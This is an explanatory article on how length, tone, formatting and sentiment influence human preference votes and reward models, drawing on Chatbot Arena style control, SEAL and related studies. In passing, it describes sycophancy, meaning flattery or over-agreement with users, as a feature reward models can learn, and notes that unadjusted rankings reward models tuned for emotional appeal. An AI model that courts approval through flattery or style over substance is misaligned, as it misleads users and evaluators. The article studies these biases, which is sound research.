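# How sentiment, verbosity and other surface features sway preference-trained AI models

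## What are preference-trained models, and when is a surface feature spurious?

A preference-trained model is an AI model that developers have tuned on judgements about which of two responses is better. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped shape chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use it because most people can pick which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

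A preference judgement covers the whole response. If the better answers in the training data also tend to be longer, more cheerful or full of bullet points, the model can learn to favour those features too. Whether that is a mistake depends on what people wanted, which is hard to infer from the data.

### From pairs to a policy

Preference-trained models learn from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers collect them. A labeller talks to a model, sees two candidate replies and marks a preference, for instance on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. They still reduced each rating to A or B before training,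 so the training data did not distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

Some developers instead collect a separate rating for each response and pair the top-rated one with a random lower-rated one. Human labels are expensive, so many teams use an AI judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses. In mathematics, developers can label a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Outside such cases, "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, as Lambert points out, and both responses may be wrong.

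The next step is to fit a reward model to the pairs. This is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a response, its score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, turns two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change any prediction.

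An invented example shows how tone can change a ranking. Someone asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A is complete, but answer B leaves out rinsing. A scores 0.4 higher, so the formula predicts that 60% of people would prefer it. Adding a cheerful opening and a warm goodbye to B, with no new information, raises its score by 0.8. B now leads by 0.4 and the prediction for A falls to 40%, although B still leaves out rinsing. The ranking changed because the original scores were close. If A had started with a lead of 2, the same rewording would have cut the prediction from 88% to 77% and left A ahead.

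The model that writes the responses is called the policy. In RLHF, the reward model scores its responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Developers include it partly because a reward model is only accurate on text similar to what it was trained on.

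A separate reward model is optional. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the ideal policy under that penalised objective takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this shows that the reward of a response equals β times the log of (policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term involves a sum over every possible response, so it takes a great deal of computation to estimate. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels.

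Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a loss that developers can compute directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The policy's own probabilities still define an implicit reward, and a surface feature can influence this reward just as it can influence an explicit reward model.

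### Odds and odds ratios

Much of the evidence on surface features is reported as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 60% chance is odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an even chance is odds of 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that A wins are exp(r_A − r_B), so the log-odds equal A's lead in score. In the kettle example, cheerfulness added 0.8 to B's log-odds, which multiplied its odds by exp(0.8), an odds ratio of about 2.2.

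Now take an invented dataset of 500 preference pairs, which makes 1,000 responses, and sort them by tone.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 300 | 200 |
| Not cheerful | 200 | 300 |

The odds of being the chosen response are 300/200 = 1.5 for cheerful responses and 200/300 = 0.67 for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and a ratio below 1 would mean that cheerful responses lose more often. The probabilities of winning are 60% and 40%, so cheerful responses are 1.5 times as likely to win, not 2.25 times.

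Logistic regression estimates odds ratios for many features at once. It models the log-odds of being chosen as a sum, a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ..., where each x is a feature and each b is its coefficient. Let x₁ be 1 for a cheerful response and 0 otherwise. Going from 0 to 1 adds b₁ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(b₁), since exp(a + b₁) = exp(a) × exp(b₁). With tone as the only feature, the table gives b₁ = ln(2.25) = 0.81. If the model also includes length and formatting, exp(b₁) is the odds ratio for cheerfulness with those held constant. For a count, the coefficient applies to each unit, so even with a coefficient of 0.002 per word, 100 extra words multiply the odds by exp(0.2), about 1.22.

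The table doesn't show which responses were paired with each other, and a pair of two cheerful responses carries no information about the effect of cheerfulness. If 120 of the 500 pairs are like that, a cheerful response was paired with a plain one 260 times, winning 180 and losing 80, and the odds are 2.25 again. If 160 pairs are like that, the record is 140 wins and 40 losses and the odds are 3.5, even though the table is exactly the same. A regression on the differences within each pair avoids this problem.

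That regression is also close to what training does. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that for simple policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, DPO reduces to logistic regression on feature differences. If cheerfulness helps to predict the labels, training will tend to give it a weight.

### When a feature counts as spurious

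A surface feature is a property of how a response is worded or laid out, such as its length, tone or number of headings. The most careful definition of a spurious feature comes from *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a study of how correcting one bias can push a model towards another. For a fixed list of features and a fixed population of prompts and responses, a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Otherwise it is "structurally relevant". True reward means the real value of the response, as opposed to the score from a reward model.

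Exclamation marks are spurious if answers with more of them are, on average, no better or worse than answers to the same prompt that match them in length, tone, accuracy and everything else on the list. They could still be more common in good answers overall.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which other features are on the list. Length counts as relevant if completeness is left off, because length then carries information about completeness, but it may become spurious once completeness is added. The definition also assumes that one feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which Lamparth and colleagues concede is fragile for anything countable. For example, a ten-word answer can't contain twenty bullet points.

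Moya and colleagues define the same idea through intervention. If the spurious features are changed and the ones that matter are held fixed, human preferences should stay the same. This is closer to an experiment that someone could run. It doesn't quite fit one of their own examples, annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses of equal quality, because changing the length or formality would change those annotators' preferences. They answer that such a feature should not determine how the model behaves, even if it influences annotators. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends partly on a decision about what the training is for. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same decision to separate target features, which the training is meant to teach, from spoiler features, which the model picks up by accident.

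Sometimes we know a feature is spurious because the experimenters planted it. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) took pairs in which the safe response always wins and inserted different numbers of one emoji into the two responses, usually more into the safe one. The emoji count predicts the label but has nothing to do with safety.

Length is much harder to classify. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats it as non-causal outright, alongside stylistic bias, and calls for a reward that is insensitive to such factors. That seems too strong, because longer answers often include something a shorter one leaves out, such as a step, an exception or a worked example. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as contributing directly to true reward, through comprehensiveness, and as having indirect effects through features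 that accompany it, such as hedging and sycophancy. Their definition therefore tends to class length as structurally relevant, and they accept that a yes-or-no label is a rough summary of something continuous.

Length is a count of words or tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), while verbosity is length that adds no useful content. Two 300-word answers have the same length, but one may say everything twice. A program can count words, but identifying verbosity requires a judgement about content. Only a preference for verbosity is clearly an error in a reward model. How concise an answer should be also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that a summary should be more concise than creative writing. A single figure for "the effect of length" averages over prompts that call for different levels of conciseness.

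Sentiment and sycophancy are also distinct, so a result about one may not apply to the other. Sentiment is how positive or negative a response's tone is. Sycophancy, in Lambert's definition, is over-agreeing with the user's stated beliefs or flattering the user, even at the cost of truth. "Great question! Happily, this is easy to fix: your total is wrong" is cheerful but not sycophantic, while "You're right, the whole project is doomed" can be sycophantic despite its negative tone. The two often occur together, but *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists agreeable tone and sycophancy as separate shortcuts, along with verbosity.

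### Why the pairs alone cannot settle it

If the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, people may have wanted length, or they may have wanted complete answers, which happened to be long. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a nearly identical example, in which responses that are both complete and succinct are rare because complete answers usually need elaboration. No analysis of the labels can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and separating features that usually occur together is possible in principle but takes a great deal of data.

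Their experiment used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction-following. They defined a "true" reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. The reward models did not see the scores. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs similar to the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two scores were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary held-out test would have missed most of this drop. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, well within the range where accuracy suffers. People want both truthfulness and instruction-following, so the experiment is about separating correlated features in general, not about tone or length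 specifically.

It also matters who labels the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask niche questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. If users judge replies to their own prompts, jargon will seem to be something users prefer in general, and you couldn't tell from the pairs that it is mainly experts who prefer it.

More data of the same kind may not help. Moya and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of DPO with small score differences, that a spurious feature receives some weight even with unlimited pairs, except in special cases. This can happen because chosen responses have more of the feature on average, or because the feature is correlated with something people do want and takes over part of its weight. One important exception is when labellers' choices depend only on the wanted features, exactly as Bradley–Terry describes, and the model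 measures all of those features correctly. The two contributions then cancel, and the spurious weight is zero. Real reward models, however, have to infer quality from text, and word count is much easier to infer than completeness.

If every complete answer in a dataset were long and every incomplete one short, a reward model that scores completeness and one that counts words could fit the labels equally well. The two models would score a short, complete answer differently, but the dataset doesn't contain one. Someone would have to write one and ask people to judge it to find out which model matches what they want.

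## Which surface features go with being chosen in human votes?

With enough preference labels, a regression can show which features the chosen responses tended to have, though the labels don't record why people chose them. The best-known collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operators use the votes to rank models. By August 2024, many people found the ranking odd because the small model GPT-4o-mini was near the top and Anthropic's Claude models were lower than their users expected. The operators suspected that the way answers were presented was affecting the votes.

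### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The Arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a strength β for each model in place of a score for each response. The strengths come from a logistic regression in which each vote has a +1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the group that ran the Arena, adds four style terms:

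P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

As in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The z terms compare the two answers' lengths in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the markup that chat interfaces display as formatted text. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, so wins that a model's longer answers can explain add less to its estimated strength.

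Each z starts as a proportional difference:

z = normalize((f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B))

Here f is the token count or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS wanted this property, because 20 extra tokens hardly matter in a long answer and double a short one. (AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, instead divides the plain difference by its standard deviation and squashes the result with a tanh function.)

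LMSYS does not define "normalize". The usual meaning is rescaling, so that the differences have a standard deviation of 1 across all votes. On that reading, a coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when the difference grows by one standard deviation. LMSYS fitted the regression three ways:

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
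| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28, which would turn an even contest into a 56–44 split. Lists seem to matter quite a lot when the regression omits length, but adding length cuts their coefficient by almost three quarters. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent appeal of lists is associated with length or something length is a proxy for. Adding the Markdown terms hardly changes the length coefficient.

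With all four terms included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place overall and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th overall and to a tie for first on a subset of hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A feature with a small average effect can still change the rank of a model that uses it unusually often or rarely. Correcting for Markdown alone moved Opus up to 8th, while correcting for length alone moved it only to 14th, presumably because Opus used less formatting than its rivals.

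### Adding tone

Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and sentiment to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, "negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" covered anger, sarcasm and clear criticism. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject itself was. They then ran the regression with and without the length and formatting terms.

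| Feature | With length and formatting | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones whether or not the regression controlled for length and formatting. Adding those controls shrank the gap between very positive and neutral answers by more than a third, from 0.088 to 0.054, because cheerful answers were also longer or more heavily formatted. Emoji had almost no association with winning once the regression included tone.

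Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Chen and colleagues describe as having strong stylistic and emotional appeal, dropped in the adjusted ranking. Claude 3.7, which they describe as more subdued, rose. An unadjusted ranking gives developers a reason to tune their models for stylistic and emotional appeal.

### Raw odds and adjusted odds

Chen and colleagues also report unadjusted win rates by tone. Each figure below is how often an answer with the tone on the left beat an answer with the tone at the top.

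| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1 (0.56 in log-odds). The regression coefficients are far smaller, but they may be in different units, so comparing them takes a little work.

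Each of the five tones is a yes-or-no feature. The difference between two answers on a tone is 1 if only A has it, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise. Replacing a neutral answer with a very positive one switches one tone off and another on, so the relevant quantity is the gap between the two coefficients, 0.0285 + 0.0258 = 0.0543. The sign of a single tone coefficient means little because every answer has exactly one tone, and on this scale adding the same amount to all five coefficients would not change any prediction.

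If the coefficients apply to a plain switch from 0 to 1, the adjusted odds ratio for very positive against neutral is exp(0.0543), about 1.06. If Chen and colleagues also rescaled the tone differences to a standard deviation of 1, a switch covers more than one unit and the effect is larger, by an amount that depends on how common each tone is. For example, if a fifth of answers are very positive, half are neutral, and the tones of two paired answers are independent, the standard deviations are about 0.57 and 0.71, and the odds ratio is exp(0.0285/0.57 + 0.0258/0.71), about 1.09. Even if only 2% of answers were very positive, the odds ratio would be about 1.2, still well below 1.8.

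Most of the drop probably comes from controlling for model strength. A plain win rate mixes votes on many models, and if the better models are also more cheerful, cheerful answers will win partly because better models wrote them. The regression attributes those wins to model strength, β. The version without length and formatting terms supports this explanation, because it still includes model strength and its odds ratio for very positive against neutral is already down to between 1.09 and 1.15, on the same two assumptions about units.

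The raw odds are a poor guide to how cheerfulness affects an answer's chances, but the adjusted odds could be too low. Five classes are a crude measure of tone, and Gemini will have misclassified some answers. If voters like a model's habitual warmth and the labels only partly capture it, some of the benefit is counted in that model's β and looks like ability.

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time, the strangest result in the table. Chen and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where users want an insult and are disappointed when the chatbot holds back. That is plausible, and it points to a gap in the regression, which has no term for what the prompt asked for.

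The win rates may also reflect whether the answers were correct. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the version of the study on the leaderboard's own blog, includes a sample answer for each tone. In the "very negative" sample, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot bluntly but correctly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. In the "negative" sample, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot complains about the wording, then answers seven, when the right answer is one. A voter could have rejected that answer because it was wrong, regardless of its tone. Two samples can't show how common this is, but the win rates would look much like these if mildly irritable answers were often wrong and harsh ones were often justified corrections.

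### Other voters and other tastes

Longer answers also tend to win outside the Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application (unrelated to the SEAL study by Revel and colleagues). During an ordinary conversation, the application offers the user a second answer from a different model and asks which is better. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the side of the screen makes no difference, the remaining 13% are ties, and the longer answer won the decided votes by odds of more than 3 to 1. These are raw odds for a very large difference in length, so they don't contradict the much smaller Arena coefficient.

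Scale AI then fitted a style-controlled regression like the Arena's, with terms for length, Markdown, loading time and whether a model was already part of the conversation. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the wordiest models, from 5th to 10th. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th, because o3 often returned plain text.

Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people associate a wait with careful thought, but accepts that something unmeasured could be responsible. For instance, a model may take longer because it is doing more work, which may make the answer better. The length coefficient from the same regression could also reflect extra work.

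An older analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), covers more kinds of tone. It uses 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including friendliness, optimism, politeness, empathy, conciseness and truthfulness. Each comparison was scored +1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from a weighted sum of the scores. The regression picked the response people had chosen in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

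No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points with the others held constant. That limit, which also applies to optimism and friendliness, is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.27 for a change from 50% to 56%. The true limit may be a little higher, because Sharma and colleagues used a statistical prior that pulls every effect towards zero. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative manner was stronger in some of their checks. Truthfulness also helped. The analysis did not include word count as a feature, so any effect of length would have been attributed to features such as "informative" or "rigorous".

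The Arena regressions and this one both require someone to choose the features in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the features from the data. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other within each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that describes each difference using only a few of its available features, here about 4 out of 32. A language model then described each feature in words, based on pairs where that feature was strong, and a second model checked the description on new pairs. A logistic regression estimated how each feature changed the predicted win rate with the difference in length held fixed.

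In the Arena data, Markdown-style formatting raised the win rate by 19 points and refusing the request lowered it by 31. A 19-point rise around a 50% win rate is an odds ratio of about 2.2, far more than the Markdown coefficients in LMSYS's regression would suggest. The two studies used different methods. Movva and colleagues' regression doesn't control for which model wrote the answer, so if stronger models use more Markdown, the Markdown estimate includes some of the effect of their strength. Movva and colleagues also measured overall formatting style, whereas LMSYS counted individual Markdown elements. Finally, they excluded mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers.

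Their most important finding about tone is that the same tone can help in one dataset and hurt in another. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations and emoji. In PRISM, where annotators talked with models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, that tone had the largest negative effect of the features compared. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and in the Arena, but less likely in hh-rlhf. A critical stance that stressed harms did well on Reddit, while people in the Community Alignment dataset preferred optimistic framing without criticism by 12 points. A coefficient for positive sentiment in the Arena therefore applies to Arena users and their prompts, and there is no good reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

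### Odds ratios in RewardBench 2

The link between being chosen and formatting or length can also change direction. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for surface patterns in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models. Its labels come from a curated test set, so they are weaker evidence of popular taste than Arena votes. A language model proposed patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for more than 300 words, and the researchers ran each one on every response. They kept patterns whose odds ratio was at least 1.5 and statistically significant after a correction for testing many patterns, then required them to pass again on data they had set aside.

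The last column here shows the share of responses without the pattern that had the label in question. It is calculated from the reported odds ratio and the reported share among responses with the pattern.

| Subset | Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share with pattern | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than 3 bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% | 41% |
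| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 | 50% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |

In the Focus subset, long answers and bullet points are associated with losing, the opposite of the Arena result. In the Factuality subset, headers are associated with winning. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

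Ravuru and Srivastava say the method recovers known reward-model biases, which seems too generous. A model trained on the Focus pairs would learn to score long answers lower, whereas the usual complaint about reward models is that they score them too high. Ravuru and Srivastava also link the apologies in Safety to sycophancy, but refusals often begin with an apology, and refusing is often the right response to an unsafe request. Their largest odds ratio, 161, is for refusal phrases in reply to prompts about personal information. Nearly every response with that pattern was chosen, so the ratio mostly reflects how the benchmark defines a good answer.

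Ravuru and Srivastava also tested each pattern separately, without adjusting for the others, so the ratios for 300 words and for bullet points may largely come from the same responses. They had no reward model to test in this part of the study, so the ratios don't show whether a model would rely on these patterns. In their experiments on text classifiers, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10 in the training data, but neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on it.

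### What the odds cannot separate

LMSYS illustrates a problem with its own length coefficient using reasoning questions, where an answer that works through the steps is longer than one that states a result, and also more likely to be right. The regression includes length but not reasoning, so it attributes the win to length. Style control then lowers the score of a model that wrote more because the question needed it. LMSYS said it hoped to address this with randomised trials. Chen and colleagues concede the same weakness for tone, since positive answers may be better on average.

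Adding more control terms corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. It can also remove too much. Longer answers are often more complete, so a ranking that holds length constant discards some real quality along with the padding. Changing an answer's length or tone without changing its content would avoid both problems, but such edits are hard to make cleanly.

Averages over voters also hide disagreement. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs had a win rate 48 points lower than answers with bullet points, one of the largest effects Movva and colleagues found. Yet they estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs.

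One association in the same dataset is misleading. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability when the user wants to hear about it because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices.

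## What happens to a reward model's ranking when responses are reworded?

The odds ratios so far describe people's choices. A reward model trained on those choices could learn the same leanings, exaggerate them or miss them, so its scores need to be examined directly. SEAL, the study that separates target features from spoiler features, does this in two ways. It regresses a reward model's scores on labelled features of the responses, much as the Arena studies did with votes. It also uses a second language model to reword some of the responses, then checks whether the reward model still ranks each pair correctly. The rewording is closer to an experiment, and it produced SEAL's main claim about tone, that changing how positive a response sounds can make the reward model rank the pair incorrectly. This claim is fairly well supported, but the odds ratios published with it are probably unreliable.

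### The labels and the two reward models

Revel and colleagues worked with 160,800 pairs of conversations from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read all 321,600 conversations and fill in a form about the last response in each. Most entries were true or false, recording whether the response was helpful, harmless, honest, coherent, eloquent, creative, manipulative, sexually explicit or a refusal, and whether it violated someone's privacy. Sentiment was rated negative, neutral or positive. Revel and colleagues had tried finer scales for other features, but GPT-4 Turbo used them inconsistently.

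Helpfulness and harmlessness are the target features, and the other 17 count as spoilers. This division is rough because it treats honesty and coherence as spoilers, though few developers would mind a model learning them.

Length was not among the features, so any effect it has will show up under other features, perhaps eloquence or helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the same dataset has the same limitation.

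Both reward models in SEAL come from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and date from early 2023. The first, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large*, learned from three datasets covering web-based question answering, summaries and synthetic instructions. The second, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, learned from those three plus hh-rlhf. Comparing the two gives an idea of what hh-rlhf taught the second model, provided that nothing else about the training changed. Both models are old and small by recent standards. Each has 435 million parameters, while many reward models from 2024 and 2025 have between 2 and 70 billion.

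### What the scores reward

The first regression explains the score of each response:

r = α_i + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... + ε

The x terms again mark which features a response has. The constant α_i captures what the two responses in pair i share, mainly the prompt, and ε is the part of the score that the features don't explain. Each β is a feature imprint, the change in score associated with a feature when the other labelled features stay the same. Because the outcome is a score rather than a yes-or-no choice, this is an ordinary linear regression and β is in points.

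Because α_i is the same for both responses, the regression in effect uses only the differences within each pair. These are some of the imprints that Revel and colleagues found:

| Feature | Model without hh-rlhf | Model with hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment (per level) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
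| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The biggest change was in harmlessness. Other things equal, the model trained without hh-rlhf scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the model trained with it scored them 2.09 points higher. Privacy violations raised the first model's scores and lowered the second's. Training therefore changed the scoring of the targeted features as the developers intended.

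It also strengthened the reward for positive sentiment by about a third, while the reward for eloquence fell by two fifths. With a sentiment imprint of 0.77, a response gains 0.77 points for each level of sentiment. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-level gain would raise its chance of being preferred in an even contest from 50% to 68%. Going from negative to positive is two levels, or 1.53 points, which would raise that chance to 82%.

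The model could have learned this from the labels. Average sentiment was 0.21 for chosen responses and 0.13 for rejected ones, apparently on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo classified 32% of chosen responses and 27% of rejected ones as eloquent, a raw odds ratio of about 1.3.

The last two rows of the table show why no single imprint should be read too literally. According to the regression, the later model takes 0.38 points off for coherence and 0.17 for honesty. Yet 87% of chosen responses were coherent, against 80% of rejected ones, and the chosen responses were also slightly more honest. This is probably because coherence overlaps heavily with helpfulness. With helpfulness held constant, the coefficient for coherence depends on unusual cases, such as responses that GPT-4 Turbo labelled helpful but incoherent. Revel and colleagues dropped features that the others predicted almost perfectly,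 but this doesn't help with moderate overlap. Eloquence and sentiment also overlap with other features.

### The pairs that stay misranked

The model without hh-rlhf gave the chosen response the higher score in 57% of the pairs, and the model with hh-rlhf did so in 74%. Revel and colleagues use the term "alignment resistance" for the remaining 26%, where the rejected response gets the higher score.

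| | Correct with hh-rlhf | Misranked with hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without hh-rlhf | 48% | 8% |
| Misranked without hh-rlhf | 26% | 18% |

The model already misranked most of these pairs before it was trained on hh-rlhf, but it had ranked the 8% in the top right corner correctly. Training corrected the ranking of about three pairs for each one it made wrong.

The later model's error rate of 26% is high, given that it was trained on these same pairs. OpenAssistant reports that this model is 69% accurate on held-out pairs from hh-rlhf, compared with 56% for the model that was not trained on the dataset.

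Some of the errors may lie in the human labels rather than the reward models. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's labels to infer which response it would have picked, comparing helpfulness first and using harmlessness to break ties. In 73% of the pairs, the two responses had the same labels, so there was no preference. In the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models did, but only 34% of the time when neither did.

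Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the human labels are noisy, and one of their examples makes that plausible. A user asks whether shooting holes in a Chinese flag would lead to jail. One response suggests finding another way to express yourself, and the other tells the user to stop asking about the United States government. Neither answers the question, so it is unclear what a model would learn from a preference between them.

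But the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they might share a bias. GPT-4 Turbo might be more likely to call a response helpful when it is fluent and upbeat, and the reward model might also score such a response higher.

Another regression uses the features of both responses to predict which pairs the later model misranks. Misranking was more common when the rejected response was eloquent, positive, helpful, harmless or a refusal, and less common when the chosen response had those features. This fits the imprints, since a model that rewards a feature will tend to misrank pairs in which the rejected response has more of it. Like the regressions on votes, this one can't show whether the features themselves cause the misranking.

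### The rewriting test

Revel and colleagues took a random 1% of the pairs, about 1,608, and had Mistral 7B, a small open language model, rewrite them. They told it to change only vocabulary and grammatical structure, keep the meaning, intent and intensity of every sentence, and leave in anything toxic or unsafe.

They then relabelled the rewritten text for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment. To focus on style, they analysed only the cases where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. A separate model scored the similarity in meaning between the original and rewritten versions at about 0.95 on average, where 1 means the same.

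After the rewriting, the later reward model ranked 71% of the pairs correctly, down from 74%. A random sample of this size has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the drop is probably not due to chance, though its true size could easily be as small as 1 point or as large as 5.

To connect the drop to particular features, Revel and colleagues defined an outcome that is 1 if the model ranked the pair correctly before the rewriting but incorrectly afterwards, and 0 otherwise. They describe a logistic regression of this outcome on changes in the labels. Each feature has four coefficients, because either the chosen or the rejected response can gain or lose it. They call the coefficients robustness scores, which is confusing because a higher score means a less robust ranking.

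| Change in label after rewriting | Coherence | Eloquence | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response lost it | −0.045 | 0.027 | **0.117** |
| Chosen response gained it | −0.004 | 0.022 | −0.012 |
| Rejected response lost it | −0.029 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Rejected response gained it | 0.006 | −0.013 | **0.098** |

For sentiment, "lost" means a move of one level towards negative, and "gained" means a move of one level towards positive. Only the two coefficients in bold are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.003. Testing twelve coefficients makes a false positive more likely, but both p-values would pass a strict correction for this, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

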